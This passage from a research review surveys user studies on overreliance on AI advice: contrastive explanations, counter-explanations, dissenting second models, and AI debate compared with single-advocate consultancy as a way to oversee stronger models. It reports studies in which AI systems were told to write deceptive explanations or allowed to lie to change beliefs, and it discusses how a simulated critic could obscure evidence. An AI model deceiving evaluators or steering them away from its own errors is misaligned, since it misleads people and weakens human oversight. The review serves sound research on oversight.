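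In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) did measure accuracy, using AI advisers that sometimes disagreed with each other. Each participant made 50 predictions of one type: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

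The table shows what participants with three advisers did when their own answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Kept a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one dissented | Switched to the correct answer: advisers unanimous | Switched to the correct answer: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
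| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimous advisers were more influential both when they were right and when they were wrong. Following them can be reasonable, because separate models that are free to disagree tend to agree more often on correct answers. But a skeptic instructed to concede will agree whether the claim is true or false.

If these rates carried over to written dialogues, people who rightly doubted a false claim would come to accept it 58% to 79% of the time when the skeptic conceded and 25% to 40% when the skeptic held out. This gap probably overstates the effect of the concession, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize when the advisers agreed, and a case that all three models got wrong may also have left participants less sure of their first answer.

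## AI explanations that argue for and against an answer

An AI system can argue that a claim is true, argue separately that it is false, and let the reader decide. Researchers call this a *contrastive explanation*. It raises objections without a simulated skeptic who gives in. In the street lamp example, one paragraph would argue that LEDs will save the town money and another would argue that they won't.

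Experiments on these explanations mostly use questions with known answers, so they can show whether the explanations lead readers to accept more wrong answers. An average score is not enough to show this, because an explanation that makes people trust an AI system more will help them when the system is right and harm them when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Checking claims with one side or both

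In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to try to fool readers, so the claims were hard to judge from memory.

One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had retrieved. A third saw a one-sided explanation, which gave a verdict and defended it. A fourth saw both the passages and this explanation. The last group saw a contrastive explanation, which argued for and against the claim without giving an overall verdict. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from the same ten passages, and the verdicts in its one-sided explanations were right 78% of the time.

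The table shows readers' accuracy, with separate columns for claims where the one-sided verdict was right and claims where it was wrong. The same split applies to readers who never saw that verdict.

| What readers saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
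| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

When the verdict was wrong, readers of the one-sided explanation accepted it 65% of the time and would have done better with no help. The contrastive explanation removed most of this overreliance, but it also lowered readers' accuracy by 14 percentage points on the claims that GPT-3.5 had got right. Overall, readers were right 74% of the time with the one-sided explanation, 73% with the passages and about 69% with the contrastive explanation.

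Which kind of explanation is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. Contrastive explanations gained 21 points on claims the model got wrong and lost 14 on claims it got right. If those figures held for other models, contrastive explanations would produce more correct judgments only when the model was right less than 60% of the time. This roughly agrees with the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which evidence for every category worked better than a recommendation when the system was often wrong. An evaluator may still prefer contrastive explanations if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, but at GPT-3.5's accuracy it would have to be about 2.4 times as bad.

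Si and colleagues also asked readers to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence averaged above 0.6 even for wrong judgments. Readers of either kind of explanation were less confident than readers of the passages, whether they were right or wrong, so seeing both sides didn't make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

### Why contrast helped, and why it didn't beat the passages

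Readers who see two opposing arguments have to compare them and can't simply adopt a single verdict. Si and colleagues read participants' reasons and found that 42% of judgments with contrastive explanations rested on which side was more convincing. Another 27% rested on both sides supporting the same answer, which the researchers had not intended. For example, one false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. Readers noticed that GPT-3.5's argument that the claim was true included the fact that there was more than one sled.

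So contrast worked partly because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending falsehoods. When it defended them well, readers had little basis for choosing between the two explanations. For example, another false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The supporting paragraph repeated this, and the opposing paragraph correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who didn't already know his rank couldn't tell which figure was invented.

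Readers could have used the passages to settle such a disagreement, which probably explains why showing both explanations did not beat showing the passages. Both explanations drew on the same passages, so they gave readers no new evidence, and they sometimes added errors. Their advantage may be speed, since readers needed about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the one-sided explanation.

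A contrastive explanation always includes a case against the claim, so readers can't treat the presence of that case as evidence about whether the claim is true. The same was true of the devil's advocate that objected to every answer. Readers have to judge how strong the case is, which helps only if the true side tends to look stronger than the false one.

### How convincing a false explanation can be

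*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with explanations written to defend the wrong answer. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise it. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason generated by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

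Among the 589 people who rated headlines, deceptive labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, deceptive labels lowered belief by 1.72 points, and deceptive explanations lowered it by a further 0.72. Most of the change in belief therefore came from the label alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), the published version of the headline experiment, reports that accurate feedback moved beliefs towards the truth with or without an explanation.

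Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing, because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid. For true headlines, the effect of invalidity could be due to chance. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. GPT-3's explanation for a headline reporting that the news channel Newsmax was planning to expand was that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both statements could be true of a channel with no plans to expand. People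 who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew the topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading one.

The town council's dialogue failed because nobody mentioned the flat yearly fee, so checking whether the arguments were valid would not have helped. A reader can find a gap in an argument more easily than a missing fact, especially if she doesn't know the subject.

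GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones defend false claims more skilfully. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several frontier models. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. But arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it.

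Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only among people who were already very confident of their own answer. Together, these results suggest that showing people arguments for both sides would now reduce overreliance less than it did in 2023, because a current model is less likely to argue for the wrong side so badly that people notice. However, nobody in these newer experiments saw both sides at once, and a false argument that is convincing on its own may look weaker beside a true one.

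### Opposing cases from a second model

The case against an answer can also come from a different model. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. An AI model gave a prediction for each review and was wrong about eight. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw the prediction and its supporting words, followed by the opposite prediction from a second model with its own highlighted words. A fourth group saw a single model's prediction, with highlights on both the words that suggested a real review and those that suggested a fake.

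People accepted fewer of the wrong predictions when they saw the second model's dissent than when they saw only the supporting words or saw evidence on both sides from one model. People may take opposing evidence more seriously when it comes from a separate source, which would fit Nemeth's finding that real dissenters are more effective than devil's advocates. The dissenting model also stated the opposite verdict, while the single model gave only one verdict, which could explain the result instead.

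Accuracy across all 20 reviews did not change significantly. If it really stayed the same, people must have newly rejected as many right predictions as wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the second model disagreed with every prediction, right or wrong. In the full set of test reviews, the models disagreed on only about 10%. A user who saw disagreement that rarely might learn more from it, because its absence would also be informative.

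### Showing doubts only to trusting users

A *counter-explanation* gives reasons why an AI system's answer may be wrong, without changing that answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether counter-explanations work better when only the most trusting users see them.

Members of the public answered grade-school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. They then gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. The system was right 71% of the time in most experiments and 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

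Doctors' trust in the system affected both kinds of error. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Rejecting correct advice is called *underreliance*.

Some participants never saw counter-explanations, some saw one with every answer, and some saw one only when their last trust rating was 9 or 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations in advance. In one, it wrote that laryngitis was the correct diagnosis but that pain in the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis or pharyngitis instead.

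Among highly trusting participants who initially disagreed with the system, the selective doubts reduced overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20% across the three versions of the experiment. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19–36%. In the version where it fell by 36%, overreliance fell by at most 23%, so underreliance must have fallen too. So at least some participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious.

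Counter-explanations helped less when they accompanied every answer. With the overconfident system, highly trusting people who always saw them did worse than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they see them every time. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause also reduced overreliance among highly trusting people, although it gave them no new information. Part of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from making people stop and think.

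They also ran a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which answered each question ten times and gave the most common answer. When trust was high, participants saw reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. When trust was low, they saw reasoning that supported the model's answer.

| Participants' trust | Error | Without explanations | With explanations matched to trust |
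|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepted a wrong answer | 56% | 42% |
| Low | Rejected a right answer | 65% | 44% |

In this version, an opposing case could appear only if the model had sometimes given conflicting answers. If the model does this more often on questions it gets wrong, the presence of an opposing case is evidence against the answer, which it would not be if the model wrote one for every question.

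The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people each, and only some of their answers came at moments of high trust. The method also depends on knowing how much each user trusts the system, and none of the five ways of estimating trust from behaviour was accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which evaluators of AI output usually can't do.

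### Explanations that point to the evidence

If one-sided explanations are dangerous because readers accept them without checking, making them easy to check should help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and degree of certainty. The verdict was right for half of the claims. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

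One group saw only the verdict and certainty. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. A third instead saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy it takes to build them, this explanation listed one passage that made the system more certain the claim was false and two that made it less certain. This resembled a contrastive explanation, although the system still gave a verdict.

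| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. In all three groups, people relied on correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than on wrong ones, so neither kind of explanation helped them much to tell the two apart. Explanations had no detectable effect on confidence. One-sided explanations increased overreliance in earlier fact-checking studies, but explaining the verdict did not clearly do so here.

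The evidence documents may have reduced overreliance on the AI system. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. In pilot sessions, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they reduced overreliance. Participants followed wrong verdicts 32–39% of the time, compared with 65% in the study by Si and colleagues, but the two rates aren't comparable because Si and colleagues required a true-or-false answer, while these participants could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer.

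In that older study, adding passages to a one-sided explanation did not reliably reduce overreliance. Its readers had ten passages averaging 188 words, whereas Warren and colleagues gave theirs two documents and explanations that named the relevant parts. Explanations may need to identify the relevant evidence as well as give a conclusion. Even then, Warren and colleagues warn, an author could cherry-pick the evidence.

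*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found little harm from explanations. Adding them to AI advice raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another, and did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

### An opposing case that stands and one that has already lost

A contrastive explanation and a dialogue with a defeated skeptic can contain the same objection. The contrastive explanation presents both cases without settling which is right, so the reader has to decide, much as a judge does when two separate debaters argue. In the dialogue, the author settles the question by having the skeptic concede, and the reader can accept that conclusion without weighing the arguments.

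A counter-explanation falls between them because the system keeps its verdict but does not answer the doubts, as in a nonrefutational message. The benefits of contrastive explanations and counter-explanations are therefore not evidence that simulated critics make evaluators more careful.

Having to write an opposing case may also change what the model finds. A model that has to argue that LED lamps will *not* save the town money needs a reason, and the best one available is the flat electricity fee. A model that has to write a skeptic for a defender to answer can stop after two objections it can answer. One model writes both sides in either case, but arguing the opposing case gives it more reason to look for a decisive fault, and may also give it more reason to invent one. In an example from Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited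 Neptune, and it counted proposed missions as visits.

A limited search found no user study that compares an opposing case left unrebutted with a skeptic who loses the argument. Readers of the dialogue would probably behave more like the group in Si and colleagues' study that saw one-sided explanations, doing well when the author is right and badly when the author is wrong. However, dialogue readers might catch wrong answers more often. When readers in the one-sided group correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself, and the objections and replies in a dialogue give a careless author more chances to contradict the verdict.

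The existing results can't settle this, because Si and colleagues' contrastive explanation added an opposing case to the one-sided explanation and also removed its verdict. Either change could have reduced overreliance. To separate their effects, researchers could give some readers both arguments followed by a verdict, with no reply to the losing side, and give others the same material as a dialogue in which the defender replies and the skeptic concedes. If both groups accepted about as many wrong answers as readers of a one-sided explanation, the verdict would be the main problem, and giving the skeptic better objections would do little to protect evaluators.

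## AI debate compared with a single AI advocate

In *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Unlike the two sides of a contrastive explanation, the systems reply to each other, and each attacks the other's arguments. The method is meant for people who have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The transcript can look much like a fictive dialogue, but each objection comes from a debater whose task is to win.

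Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. Because these experiments use questions with known answers and often record evaluators' confidence, they are the best available evidence on whether a real opponent makes human evaluators more accurate or only changes how confident they are.

### How a debate works

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, started from 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid for early research into such flights and then gave up on them as unviable. Each debate had five steps:

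1. The judge chooses the statement she believes and rates her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign one statement to each of two copies of a model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Both copies write an opening argument of up to 100 words at the same time, so neither can see the other's.
4. Each copy reads what the other wrote, and both write a second turn and then a third in the same way.
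5. The judge reads all three rounds, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

The researchers also made a second version of every debate, with the two arguments in each round in reverse order. If judges favour whoever comes last, that advantage cancels out across the two versions. The swap works only because the debaters write simultaneously. When the second debater answers the first, reversing their arguments makes the exchange incoherent, as the group's earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), points out.

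### Why an opponent should expose errors

Suppose two copies of a model debate whether LED street lamps would save a town money. If the copy arguing against the lamps has read the town's electricity contract, it will probably mention in its first turn that the town pays a flat yearly fee. The other copy can't cut this objection from the transcript or decide for itself that its answer is good enough. Debate relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

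The opponent in a debate has to attack true claims too. As with contrastive explanations, the judge therefore learns nothing from the existence of an objection and has to decide how well it stands up. She can reject a false claim for the right reason only if the opponent finds the decisive fault and she recognises it. If the opponent finds the fault in 80% of false claims and the judge recognises it in 70% of those cases, she will catch 56% of false claims this way. Even an opponent that always found the fault would raise that only to 70%.

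In the two main experiments below, the research teams instructed their models to win the debate but did not train them to win. Carro and colleagues also had to tell each copy of the model to argue a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

### One advocate with two voices

Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. The researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right half the time.

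An AI advocate that also writes its critic's lines is closer to a consultant, meaning a single AI arguing for one answer, than to a debater, even if the transcript shows two speakers.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Dialogue with a simulated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objections? | The opponent | The judge | The advocate |
| Who wins if the claim fails? | The opponent | Nobody | Nobody |
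| Who decides whether an answer is good enough? | The judge | The judge | The advocate first, through the critic's concession, and then the judge |

The dialogue protects the judge less than consultancy does in one respect, because the judge cannot ask questions. A councillor could ask a consultant how the town pays for its electricity, but the reader of a finished dialogue has only the skeptic's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. A scripted skeptic could help an advocate do this by distracting the reader with other objections.

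### Evidence hidden from the judge

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy, which uses a single advocate, in Michael's 2023 experiment, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024 with language models as debaters, and human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly.

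In these experiments, the judge lacked evidence that both debaters had. If one debater left out a passage that hurt its case, the other could quote it. The town council is in this position if the AI systems have the electricity contract and the councillors haven't read it. But many evaluators face questions they couldn't answer by reading a hidden document, so the gains from these experiments may not carry over to those questions.

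### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They assessed claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread". OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters and the single advocate, called the consultant. It could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges could not open. As consultant, it was told to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". In both formats the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

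The researchers measured accuracy and the *Brier score*, which penalises people for being confident and wrong. If p is a person's stated probability of being right, and y is 1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, the usual formula is:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

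| Format | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges' initial scores were slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Debate made their scores better than that baseline, while consultancy made them much worse than they were initially.

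The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. People who are right 60% of the time and always say "60%" score 0.24, and the judges' score after consultancy was 0.095 worse than this. Before consultancy, the same gap was only 0.029. Accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the deterioration came from the judges' confidence matching their accuracy less well. With debate, the gap shrank from 0.039 to 0.021, and a little over half of the total improvement in the score came from greater accuracy.

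The published counts also show that judges sided with the consultant in about 63% of the sessions where it defended the wrong answer, and in 84% of those where it defended the right one. These rates are very close to those for readers of one-sided explanations in the study by Si and colleagues, so the chance to ask questions doesn't seem to have protected the judges much. After a debate, judges chose the wrong side 30% of the time.

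### The role of prior belief

Debate raised accuracy by seven points both among judges with mainstream views and among those who rejected them. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in the first group and rose from 59% to 64% in the second. This contrast could be due to chance, since the researchers did not find a reliable difference between the groups in how much more debate helped than consultancy.

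Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who started out right from switching to the wrong answer. Among those whose initial confidence was below 40%, 12% switched after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Among those who were at least 70% confident, the figures were 13% and 27%. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were confident but wrong. Of these, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance. An opposing AI may therefore help evaluators who tentatively hold the right answer more than those who are confident in a wrong one.

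Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the exchange also became more confident, by 20 points with consultancy and by 10 with debate.

To find out what the debaters did differently, Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the arguments. Both models detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies. They detected attacks on inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7–8% of debates. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by supplying contrary evidence, and only occasionally by exposing bad reasoning. An author who is willing to give a simulated critic strong contrary evidence might therefore provide some of the same benefit.

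The comparison between the two formats has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. More careful judges with more practice might have improved in any format. This matters less for the finding that consultancy damaged calibration, which is based on comparing judges' scores before and after the same sessions.

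### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one format. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people and chose topics on which few people would have strong opinions, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. In three of the experiments, a single judge made each decision.

| What participants did | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
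|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

Consultancy, which uses a single AI advocate, raised confidence the most but did not improve accuracy. If the ratings are read as probabilities, people went from about 6 percentage points too confident to 25 after consultancy, and from 17 to 10 after debate. These figures are approximate because the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, but the pattern is the same if zero confidence is treated as a 50% chance of being right.

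People changed their answers more often after talking to a single AI consultant than after reading a debate, but a smaller share of those changes were to the right answer. Of the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Of the 92 who read a debate, 19 switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The debate group happened to start with below-chance accuracy, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, and with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to luck.

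Participants in the other two experiments also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. When they are included, accuracy among all 324 debate readers rose from 48.5%, which is near chance, to 58.6%, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate, and it is very unlikely to be a fluke.

Prior beliefs mattered here too. Carro and colleagues first asked people about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the group of 92, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among those who began with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the right one. Neither change was reliable on its own. Debate seems to have moved many misinformed people toward the right answer, but most of them still answered incorrectly.

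People who had read a debate were right more often when they were highly confident. In the sample that Carro and colleagues used for this analysis, they were right about 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more. An evaluator could use her own uncertainty to decide which claims need another check, as long as she remembers that a rating of 85 is higher than her likely accuracy.

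In one experiment, small groups of judges talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining the votes of three judges who had not talked to each other worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted those votes by confidence, the accuracy of these three-person groups rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

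### Advocates that are usually right

In both studies, the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, so it was wrong about half the time. Commercial AI systems normally choose their own answers and are right more than half the time on many questions. Researchers call it *open consultancy* when the consultant chooses its own answer, and this is much harder for debate to outperform.

Rahman's figures give a rough estimate of how often a consultant must be right for consultancy to match the 70% accuracy of debate. If judges still sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, the consultant would need to be right about 70% of the time. Above that, consultancy would produce more correct judgments than debate, although judges would still accept most of the consultant's errors.

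*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this more realistic position. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could consult GPT-3.5, and they knew it was usually right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers.

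Overall accuracy was 73% for people who saw both arguments and 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't. They also deferred to the model less in general, as the odds they gave its answer roughly tripled during the conversation, while the other group's rose about fivefold.

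Seeing both arguments made calibration worse, however. The Brier score was 0.376 for people who saw both and 0.329 for those who didn't. (Researchers scale the score in different ways, so these figures are not comparable with Rahman's.) Recchia and colleagues explain that people who didn't see both arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. Arguments for both sides therefore do not improve calibration in general. They helped on questions where the model was wrong but made people too doubtful on the others.

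In the second experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to similar questions themselves. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, this research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence said they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

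Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they research to check its answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the rest. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. These lists resemble a simulated critic, because GPT-4 chose which doubts about its own answer people should investigate. The suggestions didn't help even though GPT-4 had no incentive to steer people away from its errors.

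Another ten people did the research without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that seeing an answer first can narrow a search.

Recchia and colleagues caution in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), that they tested simple methods and did not try a debate with several turns. They also knew of no public experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

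### A debate with one author

The fact that consultancy misleads people does not show that simulated critics do, because adding an opponent changes several things at once. The second advocate supplies more evidence, is instructed to win, and rebuts the first. In Carro's study, participants also talked with the consultant but only read the debates. Any of these differences could explain part of the results.

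*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a format that separates the effect of a second case from the effect of rebuttals. In *double consultancy*, the judge sees a one-sided case for each answer, but neither advocate sees the other's case. If people did as well with double consultancy as with debate, debate's advantage over a single advocate would come mostly from the second case, and the rebuttals would add little. Recchia's participants read similar arguments, but they also had a conversation with the model, and none of them read a full debate.

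Carro's debates resemble a simulated dialogue in that both debaters were copies of one model and people read a finished transcript they could not influence. Accuracy still rose, so an opponent can be useful even when it shares a model with the other side and the script is fixed. But a scripted skeptic, unlike Carro's debaters, has no turn of its own in which its only task is to defeat the other side.

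None of these experiments tested a transcript that looked like a debate but came entirely from one advocate. The closest studies measured readers' opinions. Li Shi and colleagues (2024) had a language model write debates between several personas. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, these debates shifted people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but gave some protection to people with a strong tendency towards bias. In *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), 20 people rated their agreement with statements before and after reading debates between copies of GPT-4. Some of the biased debates contained hesitation and stammering, which seems to have made the bias obvious and weakened its effect on readers. A current model could write a losing skeptic who speaks much more smoothly.

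The missing experiment could use Carro's statements, with half of the advocates defending the false one. One group would read a real debate and another a lone advocate's case. A third would read a transcript of the same length and layout as the debate, in which the advocate had written both parts in order to win. The researchers would tell half of the third group who wrote it and let the other half assume it was a real debate until the study ended.

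If the scripted debate made people as accurate as the real one, the two-sided format would be enough and the opponent's independence would matter little. If people accepted false statements as often as they did from the lone advocate, the scripted opponent would not be protecting them. Any harm from hiding the authorship would show up as a difference between the two halves of the third group.

Dialogues with a simulated critic could make readers more overconfident than consultancy did. Carro's participants were less confident after a debate than after talking to a consultant, perhaps because both debaters were still arguing when the transcript ended. If the simulated critic concedes, readers lose that reason for doubt, and the exchange may also give them the impression that someone has already looked for faults. Researchers could test this by having the critic concede in half of the transcripts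 and hold out in the rest.

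## When the critic is no better than the judge

An opponent that tries hard to win can still miss the fault in a wrong answer. Suppose the town council asked a second AI system to attack the case for LED lamps, and that system knew as little about the electricity contract as the councillors did. It might produce a page of objections and leave out the only one that mattered. Researchers measure how much a critic helps by using problems that a computer can mark. They can then compare how well the critic and the judge each tell right answers from wrong ones, and check whether the judge does better with the critic's help.

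### Debate with a critic that can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested *proposer-critic debate*. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both argue their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone.

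In Carro's debates, one side always had to attack the true statement, but this critic can agree with a solution. Its agreement is some evidence that the solution is right if it would have objected to many of the wrong ones, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often the critic agrees with wrong solutions.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one grid into another. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden document to quote.

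Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything, because most of the solutions were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*. For each kind of solution, right or wrong, they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly put in that category, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 0.75 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

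The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, on a 100-point scale, compared with consultancy, and how often the judge worked through the problem on its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
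| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges and made no reliable difference to the other two. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider this smaller figure the safer estimate.

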